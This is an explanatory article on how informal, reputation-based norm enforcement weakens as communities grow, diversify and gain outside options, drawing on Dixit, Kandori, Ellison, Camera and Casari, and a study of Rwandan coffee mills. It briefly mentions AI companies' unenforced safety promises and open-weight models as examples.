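# How informal norm enforcement erodes as communities grow and diversify

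## How a community enforces norms without courts

An informal norm is a rule that the people it governs uphold themselves, without a court or a state. Much of business life has run on such rules. Where a community enforces them through reputation, members spread news of misconduct and others then refuse to deal with the offender. Scholars have described this practice among medieval merchants in the Mediterranean, cattle herders in Kenya, diamond dealers in New York and traders on eBay. The economist Dixit (2004) points out in *Two-Tier Market Institutions* that most of these case studies also stress how newcomers and growing contact with outsiders strain the system. A similar question now arises for the companies that train advanced AI systems, because courts mostly do not enforce the safety promises these companies have made.

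Whether a rule is informal depends on who backs it. In *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, Posner and Rasmusen (1999) define a norm as a social rule that does not depend on government for either its announcement or its enforcement. They count a country club's regulations as norms, so a norm can be written down, but Setman and Kelly (2020) note in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that it need not be written to influence behaviour. Norms can also overlap with law, as the norm against stealing does. The handbook chapter *Norms in Law and Economics* reserves the word for regular behaviour accompanied by a feeling of obligation, which excludes mere habit.

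### From a breach to a loss

Suppose a cloth wholesaler lets a shopkeeper take goods now and pay in sixty days. The sum is too small to be worth a lawsuit. If the shopkeeper sells the cloth and keeps the money, the wholesaler notices on the sixty-first day and tells the other wholesalers in town. They agree that he has cheated her and refuse to supply him from then on, so he gains the price of one consignment but loses his suppliers.

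McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, studied private firms that gave customers credit even though they had no courts to enforce contracts and struggled to find trading partners. Firms trusted a customer more when that customer would have had difficulty finding another supplier. They gave more credit to customers they had known longer, had checked beforehand or had met through business networks. Managers regularly met in teahouses and bars to exchange information, according to a Newswise press release on the study. The advantage of a network introduction lasted, which suggested to McMillan and Woodruff that networks also punish defaulters, a plausible inference from the pattern of credit.

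Each step between the breach and the loss can fail. A lender can easily tell that a debt is unpaid, but a buyer may never discover that a seller has diluted the oil. Even a victim who knows may keep quiet. Buyers and sellers on eBay once rated each other, so a cheated buyer who left a bad rating risked getting one in return. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of game-theoretic research, cites evidence that sellers retaliated in 2006 and 2007. They tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

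The people who hear the news must then recognise the conduct as a breach. Economists usually model cheating as clearly defined, but Dixit concedes that in practice it is often ambiguous. A shopkeeper who pays three weeks late after a flood may or may not have broken the rule. Accusations can also be mistaken or malicious. To remove the accuser's motive for lying, Dixit suggests that it may work better to exclude the offender, or fine him for the benefit of a third party, than to make him compensate the accuser.

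When the other wholesalers turn the shopkeeper away, they impose a collective punishment, which here means a sanction by members the offender did not wrong. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed mathematically that purely self-interested people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation this way. In one of his examples they need no gossip, since each person knows only what has happened to him. Someone who meets a cheat stops cooperating with later partners, who then do the same, and the breakdown threatens the original offender too. Wolitzky is sceptical that real communities can rely on this. He argues that once a model includes a little incomplete information, enforcement requires sanctions against the particular offender, which require a good deal of information and communication.

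How much an offender loses depends on his stake in the community, which is the value of staying in good standing minus the value of his outside option. The outside option is the best he can get after leaving or being expelled. The stake can be social as well as financial. Wolitzky describes research by Dean Karlan and colleagues in two shantytowns in Lima, which models friendships as collateral. A borrower who defaults loses his tie to the lender, or to the acquaintances who vouched for him. The researchers measured a friendship's value by the time people spent together, and found that the usefulness of a chain of acquaintances for borrowing depended largely on its weakest link. On an online platform the stake may be much smaller, because a disgraced seller can often return under a new name and do no worse than a newcomer, however many people have heard about him.

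### The condition for a norm to hold

These steps combine into one condition. A member has reason to keep the norm when

g < d × p × q × (V_in − V_out)

Here g is the one-time gain from a breach, and d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the member gives to the future. The chance that someone detects the breach and the news reaches those who matter is p. The share of those people who act on the news is q, which falls if they don't see the conduct as a breach, or if they do but deal with the offender anyway. V_in is the value of good standing, V_out is the value of the outside option, and V_in − V_out is the stake.

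The formula is a simplification for the purposes of this reference, and none of the works named here states it in this form. Its core is standard. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives the requirement for honesty in a community as an immediate gain smaller than the expected future loss. For two partners who would fall back on a formal contract after a betrayal, he writes

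V(cheat) + V(formal)/r ≤ V(honest) + V(honest)/r

where r is the rate at which they discount the future. Rearranging gives V(cheat) − V(honest) ≤ [V(honest) − V(formal)]/r. The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the stake, which Dixit adds up over all later periods by dividing by r. V_in and V_out are already totals of that kind, so d only has to discount them for the delay before they begin. In a community most of the loss comes from people who were not party to the deal, which is why p and q enter. Dixit's discount rate also reflects the chance of surviving to the next period: a trader who expects to be out of business by spring has a low d, whatever his temperament.

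In the shopkeeper's case, with figures chosen for illustration, keeping the unpaid cloth would bring him 30. He weights the future at 0.9 of the present. There is an 80% chance that the news reaches the other wholesalers, and 90% of them would act on it. Good standing is worth 100 to him and buying for cash in the next town is worth 40, so losing his standing would cost him 60. His expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 60, or about 38.9. He pays his debt because this is more than the 30 he would gain by keeping the cloth.

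| Change from the baseline | p | q | Stake | Expected loss | Does the norm hold at g = 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 60 | 38.9 | Yes |
| p falls by a quarter | 0.60 | 0.90 | 60 | 29.2 | No |
| q falls by a quarter | 0.80 | 0.675 | 60 | 29.2 | No |
| Stake falls by a quarter | 0.80 | 0.90 | 45 | 29.2 | No |
| p, q and the stake each fall by a tenth | 0.72 | 0.81 | 54 | 28.3 | No |

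Because the terms multiply, a given proportional fall in any one of them reduces the expected loss equally. The last row perhaps shows the more realistic danger. If any one term fell by a tenth, the expected loss would still be 35, comfortably above the gain, but three such falls together break the norm.

Growth mainly lowers p, and Dixit has modelled how the spread of news lags behind a community's growth. Better opportunities elsewhere raise V_out, which shrinks the stake. Cultural distance mainly lowers q, because differences in language, standards and social ties make conduct harder to judge and sanctions harder to apply. These pairings are rough, since a language barrier also slows gossip, which lowers p.

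The formula leaves out conscience. Posner and Rasmusen imagine a worker who could steal 30 from his employer with no chance of detection (p = 0), so reputation cannot restrain him. But he stays honest if his guilt would outweigh the 30, and an employer who knows this will hire him. Guilt in effect reduces g, so a community whose members feel it strongly can keep them honest even when p is low. The formula also counts losses only for offenders. Where false accusations are common, honest members lose business too, so V_in drops for everyone and honesty is worth less.

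### Why anyone bothers to punish

A wholesaler who lost nothing when the shopkeeper defaulted may still give up a profitable sale each time she turns him away. Her refusal benefits every creditor in town, including those who quietly keep supplying him. Punishment is therefore a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they contribute to it, and each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Theorists can solve this problem by assuming that members also punish those who fail to punish, and then those who fail to punish *them*, without end. Dixit finds this "somewhat unsatisfactory", but Posner and Rasmusen report something like the first stage in Corsica, where people ostracised anyone who would not avenge an injury.

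Dixit thinks the problem may be less acute than it looks. Many experiments have found that people will punish antisocial behaviour even when doing so leaves them considerably worse off, and he finds it easy to think of evolutionary reasons for such an instinct. He adds that in a small group with social and cultural ties beyond trade, a shared expectation of collective punishment can arise and persist. The group can then exclude a cheat without orders from a central authority, as long as accurate information about the cheating spreads.

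Researchers disagree about how much the experiments prove. In *Reciprocity*, a review of the evidence on punishment, Guala (2012) accepts that people in laboratories pay to punish others but doubts that real communities depend on this. Most experiments prevent the punished player from retaliating. In the few that allow it, players retaliate against about a quarter of the sanctions, and punishment no longer improves cooperation. Guala also examines 171 episodes of punishment that the anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded among the bushmen of Botswana, and finds that the punishers almost never suffered a material loss. Most of the sanctions were symbolic. Gossip takes little effort, and when a whole group shuns someone, no individual bears the full burden. This evidence weakens Dixit's appeal to instinct but not his point about close-knit groups, because sanctions like these work best in such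 groups.

Refusing to deal with a known cheat can even benefit the punisher, because, as Posner and Rasmusen observe, it keeps her from being the next victim. A wholesaler who denies credit to a shopkeeper who has defaulted protects herself, and her refusal also benefits others by punishing the breach. This holds only when the breach suggests a danger to her. If the shopkeeper offers cash, or has only ever cheated strangers, refusing him means losing a sale for the sake of others, and q will probably be lower.

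Evidence from daily life also suggests that people favour sanctions that take little effort or risk. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) had 257 Dutch participants report the norm violations they encountered over two weeks. Participants gossiped about the offender in 44.1 per cent of cases, confronted them in 35.4 per cent and avoided them in 34.8 per cent. Participants with less power than the offender confronted less and gossiped more, as would be expected if they feared retaliation. The experimental study *Gossip Versus Punishment* likewise found that people use costly punishment less when they can also gossip.

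Doing nothing is easier still. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026), 314 adults in Quebec were asked how they would react to written scenarios, and in about 73 per cent of cases they said they would do nothing. The offences were about as serious as swearing at a daycare centre, and almost all the respondents were women, so the figure is weak evidence about merchants. In the second part of the experiment, participants saw other people mostly gossip, or mostly exclude or confront offenders. They then chose that response more often themselves, even though they were judging different offences. If that carries over to trade, q depends partly on what members see each other do. It might also fall when they see offences go unanswered, but the experiment did not test this.

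### Three meanings of erosion

People who say that a norm has eroded may mean that members break it more often. This happens when the expected loss from a breach drops below the gain for more of them. They may instead mean that members punish breaches less often, or that formal rules now serve the norm's purpose. Each of these changes can occur without the others, and a decline in punishment is easy to misread.

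*Norms in Law and Economics* reports that Robert Ellickson, who studied how cattle farmers in northern California settle disputes, considers routine punishment of people caught breaking a rule the best evidence that the rule works. Yet members seldom have to carry out a threat that works. Dixit takes it as a sign of health that only 30 to 40 trades a year at the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had some 2,000 members and many visitors, ended in an arbitrator's judgment. The two views are compatible if we measure the share of known breaches that members punish. A fall from forty sanctions a year to ten is reassuring if known breaches fell from fifty to twelve, but if they rose to two hundred, members are punishing only 5% of them and the norm has almost stopped working.

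Formal rules can replace informal enforcement while conduct stays the same or improves. eBay added more formal governance as its market grew. Meg Whitman, then its chief executive, said the company had sensed that fraud would become an issue once its users resembled the population of New York City more than that of Los Gatos, a small town in California. The new rules came from a company rather than a state, but their enforcement no longer depended on users alone. Posner and Rasmusen describe a slower replacement, in which private vengeance declined as legal methods of preventing crime improved. They think the slowness was useful, because if an old norm disappears before its successor is ready, neither deters anybody in the meantime.

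## Why enforcement weakens as numbers grow

In a town with a dozen wholesalers, everyone knows everyone else and news of a default gets round within days. As a community grows, its members' circles of acquaintances usually do not keep pace. In his lecture notes, Dixit considers a random network of n people in which any two know each other with probability s. The chance that two given people have at least one acquaintance in common is

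A(n) = 1 − (1 − s²)^(n−2)

If everyone knows about 50 others, chosen at random, two members of a community of 200 almost certainly share an acquaintance who could pass on gossip. The chance falls to about 71% in a community of 2,000, 22% in one of 10,000, and 0.25% in a city of a million. Gossip can spread further in real networks, where people form tight clusters and a few long links between clusters are enough to connect distant strangers through a short chain of acquaintances. But it reaches them only if each person in the chain passes it on.

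### Traders on a circle

Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, built a model of what happens when news fades with distance. Traders live all around a circle of circumference 2L, so nobody is farther than L from anybody else. Distance can be geographic, economic or social. The model has two periods. In each of them every trader meets a random partner, and in the first the two play a prisoner's dilemma: each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both are honest than if both cheat. Distance matters in three ways:

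- Meetings become rarer with distance at rate α. The chance of meeting a partner at distance x is proportional to e^(−αx).
- News fades at rate β. A person at distance y from the victim hears of the cheating with probability e^(−βy).
- Gains from trade rise at rate θ. A partner at distance x offers a potential gain proportional to e^(θx), as when a wool town trades with a wine region.

A trader considering cheating compares the immediate gain with what he may lose in the second period, when a partner who has heard about it will treat him worse. News that he cheated a neighbour spreads among the people he will probably meet next, while news that he cheated someone far away spreads mostly among people he would seldom have met anyway. Traders therefore stay honest without outside enforcement only with partners closer than some distance X.

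In a small world, even the farthest partner is close enough for honest trade, so this limit does not matter. It starts to matter at a critical size, L*, where a trader is indifferent between honesty and cheating when he meets the person directly opposite him on the circle.

Suppose the circle grows a little beyond L*. Newcomers settle on the far side and push apart two people, Anna and Ben, who used to live at the same spot opposite our trader. Both are still at distance L* from him. Before, Ben was certain to hear if the trader cheated Anna. Now Ben may not, which makes cheating safer, and the larger β is, the safer it becomes. But the newcomers between Anna and Ben also give the trader more to lose. They will probably hear the news because they live near his victim, and they offer him the largest gains because they live farthest from him. This pushes him towards honesty, more strongly when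 θ is large.

In Dixit's numerical calculations, the loss of news outweighs the added gains for plausible parameter values. The reach of honesty then shrinks as the world expands, so our trader can no longer be trusted with Anna, although neither of them has moved. As the world grows without limit, X falls towards a floor, but if β is large, honesty disappears entirely at some finite size. If β is small relative to θ, so that news travels well and distant partners are very valuable, growth beyond L* need not reduce the reach of honesty.

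### The sizes that fare worst

Dixit measures the value of honesty that reaches up to distance X in a world of size L as

V(X, L) = [α/(α − θ)] × [1 − e^(−(α−θ)X)] / [1 − e^(−αL)]

This adds up the gains from partners at every distance up to X, weighting each gain by the chance of meeting that partner. The denominator makes the chances over the whole circle add up to one. α must be greater than θ, so that the chance of meeting falls faster with distance than the gain grows.

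With α = 1 and θ = 0.5, universal honesty yields 2 × 0.393/0.632, or 1.24, in a world of size L = 1. In a world of size L = 3 it would yield 1.64, because traders could also profit from more distant partners. But if honesty reaches only X = 1 in the larger world, it yields 0.83, a third less than in the smaller one. Traders are still honest with their near neighbours, but now meet them only 67% of the time. Honesty would have to reach about X = 1.79 for the larger world to match the smaller one. X = 1 is assumed for this example, and the true reach would depend on β and on the payoffs from cheating.

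A community that has outgrown its own enforcement can pay for external enforcement, such as courts. Dixit assumes that external enforcement secures honesty everywhere at a cost c, so it yields V(L, L) − c. The table continues the example with L* = 1, c = 0.5, and honesty without courts always reaching a distance of 1.

| Size of the world (L) | Value if everyone is honest at no cost | Self-enforcement, reaching X = 1 | External enforcement | Better of the two |
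|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Medium-sized worlds do worst because they are too large for honesty to be self-enforcing everywhere and too small for external enforcement to be worth its cost. In Dixit's model the dip would usually be deeper than in the table, because X would shrink instead of staying at 1. The value of universal honesty in this example never exceeds 2, so if external enforcement cost more than about 0.76, no larger world would do as well as the small self-governing one. Dixit jokingly calls this the "anti-globalization theorem".

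Growth in this model means greater distance rather than more people. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* separates the two by imagining a single monitor whose cost of checking a trade rises in proportion to distance. If twice as many traders live at every point of the circle, the monitor has twice as many trades to check, but each costs the same as before. If the circle becomes twice as long, each trade costs twice as much to check on average. A diamond market should therefore grow more easily by adding dealers in its own street than by adding dealers in other countries, unless it splits the monitoring between local groups.

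Dixit's circle model also leaves out how people might respond to growth. He acknowledges that he compares worlds of different sizes instead of following one world as it expands, which omits collective decisions and the difficulty of abandoning an old system. *Does Trade Foster Contract Enforcement?* (Anderson 2008) models a case in which growing trade can lead traders to improve their rules. In *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, Leeson accepts that collective punishment fails in large and diverse populations, but argues that strangers can reduce the distance between them by sending signals before they trade. These arguments cast more doubt on the conclusion that large communities must do badly than on the claim that gossip and shunning weaken.

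### Cooperation among anonymous strangers

Dixit's traders may have heard about the person they are dealing with, but Kandori showed that a community can sustain cooperation even without such information. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) strengthened the result. Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of slides from Northwestern University, sets out the framework Kandori and Ellison share. In every period, each member of a community plays a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner. Nobody learns who their partner is or sees what happens in other pairs, so members cannot shun a particular cheat. Instead, they cooperate until they encounter a defection, then defect against everyone forever.

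Under this rule, defection spreads from person to person until it reaches the one who started it. If he cares enough about the future, this prospect deters him from defecting. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by breaking the rule while everyone else follows it.

When people who are cheated start cheating others, defection eventually spreads back to the person who started it, but this takes longer in a larger community. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, calculated the effect for 12 people who play in pairs and weight each period at 0.9 of the one before. With games weighted this way, a defector meets cooperators in about 30% of them, including the first. The same calculation for a community of four gives 19%. The figure approaches 100% in a very large community, because the defector almost never meets anyone to whom defection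 has spread. Members must therefore put more weight on the distant future to deter him as their numbers grow, and at any fixed level of patience the norm eventually fails.

Kandori's rule also requires a member to defect after she meets her first defector, which she may not want to do. She knows that defection has not spread far, and she could slow it by continuing to cooperate, which may be worth more to her than the gain from defecting. Kandori deals with this by assuming that a cooperator loses a great deal when she meets a defector, but Pei points out that this loss would have to become implausibly large as the community grows. A single mistake also destroys cooperation permanently.

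Ellison solved much of this by making the punishment milder. At the end of every period, all members see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they forgive everything and return to cooperation. A higher chance of amnesty weakens the deterrent but makes members more willing to punish, because cooperating to slow the spread of defection achieves less if the defection may soon end anyway. Ellison proved that a balance between the two always exists if members are patient enough. He sets the chance of amnesty so that a member is just indifferent about being the first to defect. Once others have defected, one more defector adds less to the spread, so a member who has been cheated prefers to defect.

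He also found a way to do without the shared random number. Players can treat every tenth period, say, as a separate game, so that they answer a defection only ten periods later, then twenty, and so on. This weakens the punishment much as an amnesty would. In later theoretical work, Camera (2024) combines direct sanctions with a community sanction that comes and goes in cycles. This cyclical sanction deters defection less than permanent punishment does, but people have a stronger reason to carry it out.

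With the amnesty, cooperation survives mistakes if they are rare and independent of each other. Pei explains that people who always defect are a harder problem. A member who has met several defectors may conclude that the community contains many such people and see no point in cooperating after an amnesty. Larger communities are more likely to include at least one person who always defects. If one person in a hundred does, the chance is 18% in a community of 20 and 99% in a community of 500.

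Contagion can also fail to deter cheating in trade between buyers and sellers. In Pei's example, a buyer who has received shoddy goods from one seller still does best to trust the next, who is probably honest. Since she has no reason to punish the next seller, the threat of contagion does not restrain the first. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz in which buyers delay punishment until they can expect many others to have been cheated too. It works for large communities, but only if members are very patient and follow an elaborate timetable.

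Kandori's other main result is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome without contagion if every member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically. If the labels are accurate, the community's size matters much less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* likewise associates exclusion with small groups, whose members can observe one another accurately, and contagion with large groups, where information is poorer. Contagion can sustain cooperation among strangers, but universal defection is always an equilibrium too, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium people will reach.

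### Experiments on group size and monitoring

In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) studied this question with 160 students at Purdue University. The students played in "economies" of four, and a computer paired them at random within their economy each period. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, and two defectors earned 10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator earned 5. After each period there was a 95% chance of another. With these payoffs, contagion can sustain full cooperation if that chance is at least 44.3%, so every economy could in theory have cooperated throughout.

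Camera and Casari varied what the students could see and do:

| Information and options | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Own pair only, no identities | 59.5% |
| Everyone's actions, no identities | 58.6% |
| Own pair only, with the option to pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% |
| Everyone's actions, with identities | 81.5% |

More information helped only when the students could connect conduct with a person. The option to punish a partner directly worked almost as well, partly because victims could punish instead of spreading defection. Cooperators who paid to punish a defector cooperated in the next period 75.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who did not pay. But the fines destroyed earnings, so this treatment achieved only 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 82% when identities were visible.

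To examine the effect of group size, Camera and Casari ran four more sessions with economies of 14, in which students again saw only their own pair. Cooperation averaged 23.6%. These students played the game only once, whereas those in economies of four played it five times and improved with experience. The fairer comparison is therefore with the first two rounds in the small economies, when cooperation was still much higher, at 55.2%. In the large economies, 55.3% of students cooperated in the first period, but cooperation fell sharply as they played.

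Earlier experiments with larger groups had found similar or lower levels of cooperation. Camera and Casari report that cooperation averaged only 6.3% in a study by Duffy and Ochs with groups of 6 to 14. However, that study also used a shorter expected game and payoffs that rewarded cooperation less, so group size explains only part of the gap.

In *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012) found that students used widely differing strategies and that permanent defection after a breach, which contagion theory assumes, described individual play poorly. Even the students in the 2009 experiment who could see everyone's record mainly punished those who had cheated them personally and tended to disregard what a partner had done to others.

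Such personal retaliation can work in a group of four, because any two members meet in a third of all periods. It loses force quickly as numbers rise. For the payoffs in this experiment, it deters defection in a group of N people only if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)/3

where δ is the chance that the game continues. Camera and Casari give the result for a group of four, which is 0.5. Extending the calculation gives 0.81 for a group of 14 and 0.97 for a group of 100. Large groups therefore need collective punishment most, and these students supplied little of it. In the terms of the enforcement condition, q was low even though the news reached everybody.

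Later work confirmed the effect of size under tighter control. In *Money and trust among strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) gave people repeated chances to help an anonymous partner who changed over time. The groups ranged from 2 to 32 people, according to Pursuit's news item on the study, *How Money Changes Trust*. Cooperation was lower in larger groups, even though the researchers kept monitoring and the payoffs from cooperation the same.

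They then introduced tokens with no value of their own. Participants began giving help in exchange for tokens, and cooperation no longer fell as groups grew. A token, like Kandori's label, is a sign that its holder has helped somebody, so strangers can reward past help without knowing each other's histories. In *Partners or Strangers?*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari let participants choose between fixed partnerships and groups of strangers in which they could earn more. Without money, participants were reluctant to join the larger groups, and cooperation collapsed when they did. This pattern reversed only where a stable system of money emerged.

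Other experiments suggest that numbers alone do not cause the decline. Duffy and Xie kept the population at 12 and found significantly more cooperation when participants played in groups of six than in groups of two. This fits their theory, because a defection in a group of six has five witnesses, who all spread defection further. Artinger and Vulkan (2016) found in *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* that overall cooperation was stable across online groups of 4 to 100 people. They also note that 97% of studies of cooperation have used groups of 2 to 10, so there is little laboratory evidence about large groups.

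Evidence on whether punishment works in large groups is mixed. Duffy and Xie cite a study by Xu and colleagues that compared groups of 4 and 40 people who contributed to a common fund and could punish one another. Punishment was effective in the large groups when each member's return from a contribution was the same as in the small groups, but not when the group's total return was the same and each member therefore received a smaller share. Members of a growing community may thus lose interest in its norms if each of them gains less from any one person's good conduct.

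### What cheap communication changes

In Dixit's model, cheaper communication lowers β. With β = 1, 14% of people at a distance of 2 from the victim hear of an offence, but with β = 0.1, 82% do. This should raise the critical size of the community. It also increases the chance of the exceptional case in which growth beyond that size does not reduce the reach of honesty. In *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, Dixit accepts that modern technology has largely removed the rising cost of sending news to more people.

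The same technology also connects traders with more distant partners, which lowers α. Suppose that α falls from 1 to 0.6 in the earlier example with L = 3, while honesty still extends only to X = 1. Traders then meet partners within that distance 54% of the time instead of 67%, and the value of honesty falls from 0.83 to 0.68. In practice, a lower β would probably extend the reach of honesty, so the net effect depends on whether news or trade spreads faster.

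When accusations are easier to post, a larger share of them can be false. Imagine a market of 1,000 traders in which 20 cheat and every victim complains. If rivals and confused customers also accuse 10 honest traders, two-thirds of the accused are guilty. If easier posting raises the number of honest traders accused to 50, only 29% of the accused are guilty, and anyone who refuses to deal with the accused will mostly turn away honest traders. Sensible traders would start to ignore accusations. In the enforcement condition, p would rise because news reaches more people, but q would fall because fewer of them act on it.

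Somebody therefore has to check what happened, which often requires local knowledge. A neighbour may know that the accuser has made similar complaints before. Dixit observes that merchants who exchanged news by letter needed a personal relationship with the sender before they could trust the news. Checking also involves judgment, and a local judge may favour a compatriot over a foreigner. These problems still grow with distance, even when sending the accusation takes no effort.

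## What happens when members can do well outside the community

Expulsion can fail even when everyone hears about an offence and acts on it. The shopkeeper in the earlier example paid for his cloth because good standing with the wholesalers was worth 100 to him, and buying for cash in the next town was worth only 40. Suppose a supplier in the next town starts to offer credit. Once trading there is worth more than about 54, the shopkeeper expects to lose less by defaulting than the 30 he gains by keeping the cloth, even though the wholesalers would still gossip about him and refuse to supply him.

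Some entrants never needed the community. For example, a national chain might open a shop in the town and stock it from its own warehouse. The local wholesalers cannot cut off its supplies, so it has no stake in the community and gossip makes no difference. The chain may still pay its debts because it fears the courts or its own customers. If it also sells wholesale to other shops, it gives them an alternative to the local wholesalers.

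A long-standing member can also gain an alternative to the community. A farmer may find a second buyer, and someone whose AI system refuses a request may switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The member's stake in the community then shrinks, perhaps gradually. His conduct doesn't change until cheating would benefit him more than staying honest, but a smaller temptation would now be enough to make him cheat.

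An offender may instead start again under another name or in another place, as defaulters who fled Italian cities did. His outside option is then the value of a newcomer's position minus the cost of starting again. If that position is worth 85 to the shopkeeper and starting again costs him 5, his outside option is 80 and his stake is only 20. A more prosperous market does little to deter him, since he would enjoy most of the benefit under his new name. Making it harder for newcomers to get started would deter him, but it would also hurt honest newcomers.

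### How a better alternative can leave everyone worse off

Dixit's condition for honesty, which appeared earlier with a formal contract as the fallback, applies to any repeated dealings in which people have an outside option. If F is what each person earns per period after cooperation ends, they cooperate as long as

V(cheat) + F/r ≤ V(honest) + V(honest)/r

The table compares the left side (the value of cheating) with the right side (the value of honesty) at a discount rate of 0.1, when cheating brings in 150 once and honesty brings in 100 every period.

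| Fallback per period (F) | Value of cheating | Value of honesty | What each person earns per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 750 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 95 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 96 | 1,110 | 1,100 | 96 |
| 99 | 1,140 | 1,100 | 99 |
| 110 | 1,250 | 1,100 | 110 |

Cooperation survives while F, the payoff from the fallback, is at most 95. At F = 96, each person would like to cheat and collect 150, but the others foresee this and refuse to trust anyone. They all take the fallback and earn 96 instead of the 100 they would have earned by cooperating honestly. A small improvement in the fallback has therefore left everyone worse off, even though nobody preferred it to honest cooperation.

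Rearranged, the condition is F ≤ V(honest) − r × [V(cheat) − V(honest)]. An alternative does harm when its value is above this limit but below V(honest), or between 95 and 100 in this example. Nobody is tempted by a poorer alternative, and people are glad to leave for a better one. If r were 0.3, the harmful range would start at 85, so a wider range of alternatives harms people who are impatient. Dixit concludes that partly improving the courts can undermine informal agreements that worked better than the courts do.

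The collapse is sudden partly because of the assumption that people cannot adjust their dealings. Suppose they could agree on more cautious deals, which bring in 98 for honesty and 110 for cheating. They could then sustain cooperation as long as the outside alternative, F, was worth no more than 96.8. With an alternative worth 96, they would lose 2 per period instead of 4.

### Cheaper contracts and smaller networks

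Informal networks often persist alongside working courts. *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2006) models why they persist and when courts start to displace them. In each round, one randomly chosen trader out of 1,000 sees what a deal with each of the others would be worth and chooses a partner. Each side earns between 0 and 1 from an honest deal. Traders rely on trust within their own networks, and if one cheats another, the two never trust each other again. Traders don't tell each other about cheating, so a cheat loses only that partner.

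A larger network offers more choice. The best of n possible deals is worth n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.91 with ten partners and 0.98 with fifty. But here too, personal retaliation loses force as numbers rise. The largest number of partners with whom honesty holds is

n* = αδ / [b(1 − δ)]

rounded down to a whole number. Here α is the chance that a given trader gets to choose in a round, δ is the weight he gives to the next round, and b is the extra gain from cheating. With α = 0.001, δ = 0.85 and b = 0.0001, a trader can have 56 partners.

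Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson then let traders buy contracts that a court enforces perfectly. A trader can make a contract with anyone outside his network, including someone he once cheated. They computed the results for different costs:

| Cost of a contract | Partners in the network | Chance that a trader uses a contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 56 | 1% |
| 0.06 | 54 | 3% |
| 0.02 | 13 | 76% |

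Someone who cheats a partner loses out only when that partner would have offered a better deal than both the rest of the network and a contract. When contracts are cheap, this seldom happens, so the penalty for cheating shrinks and only a small network can stay honest. Contracts that cost 0.08 or more do not reduce the network's size at all. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore warn against concluding that the law is irrelevant where people rarely use it, since it may be too expensive.

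Traders can lose when contracts become cheaper, because their network shrinks and they have to pay for contracts more often. In this example, they lose only slightly. When the cost of a contract falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the average deal's value to the trader who chooses it, after any contract cost, falls from roughly 0.983 to 0.982. If contracts were free, that value would be about 0.999, and traders would do best without a network. The model leaves out gossip and cultural ties, which Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson expect would make real networks more durable.

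### Coffee mills in Rwanda

*Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2020) examines how informal agreements change when farmers gain more places to sell. Rwandan farmers sell coffee cherries to mills, which must process them within hours of picking. A mill may also provide loans and farm supplies before the harvest, hold back part of the payment until afterwards, and later help with expenses such as school fees. Courts do not enforce these promises, so a farmer can take a loan and then sell her cherries to another mill, and a mill can keep the money it held back.

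Many farmers want late payment because they have few other ways to save. Without it, some process cherries at home and sell them when they need cash, although this brings in only about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries, compared with 200 from a mill.

Macchiavello and Morjaria's model applies the fallback condition to the farmer. When a rival mill opens nearby, the original mill has to pay her more to keep her loyal, including a larger payment after the harvest. But the more it owes her then, the more it gains by defaulting, so its promise to pay also becomes less credible. Competition also cuts the mill's profits and makes it more likely to close. Even farmers who cannot reach the new mill then have less reason to trust the original one.

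To test this, Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed 178 mills, nearly all those operating in 2012, and 881 farmers. They combined the answers about loans, supplies, late payments and other help into an index of informal agreements, and counted each mill's rivals within 10 kilometres. Rivals might choose to open near badly run mills, so simply comparing mills with more and fewer rivals could mislead. To avoid this, they used an engineering model that identifies good mill sites from features such as springs, roads and coffee trees. They compared mills whose immediate surroundings were equally suitable but where the land 5 to 10 kilometres away was not. Suitable land at that distance attracts rivals but should not otherwise affect the mill.

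Each additional rival lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations, and help before the harvest, late payment and help afterwards all declined. Mills' processing costs, excluding the price of cherries, rose by about 7% because deliveries became smaller and less regular. Farmers received about 1% more per kilogram of cherries but sold a smaller share of their crop to mills and processed more at home. Their coffee revenue fell by about 8%, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. As in the numerical example, a better alternative seems to have left both sides worse off.

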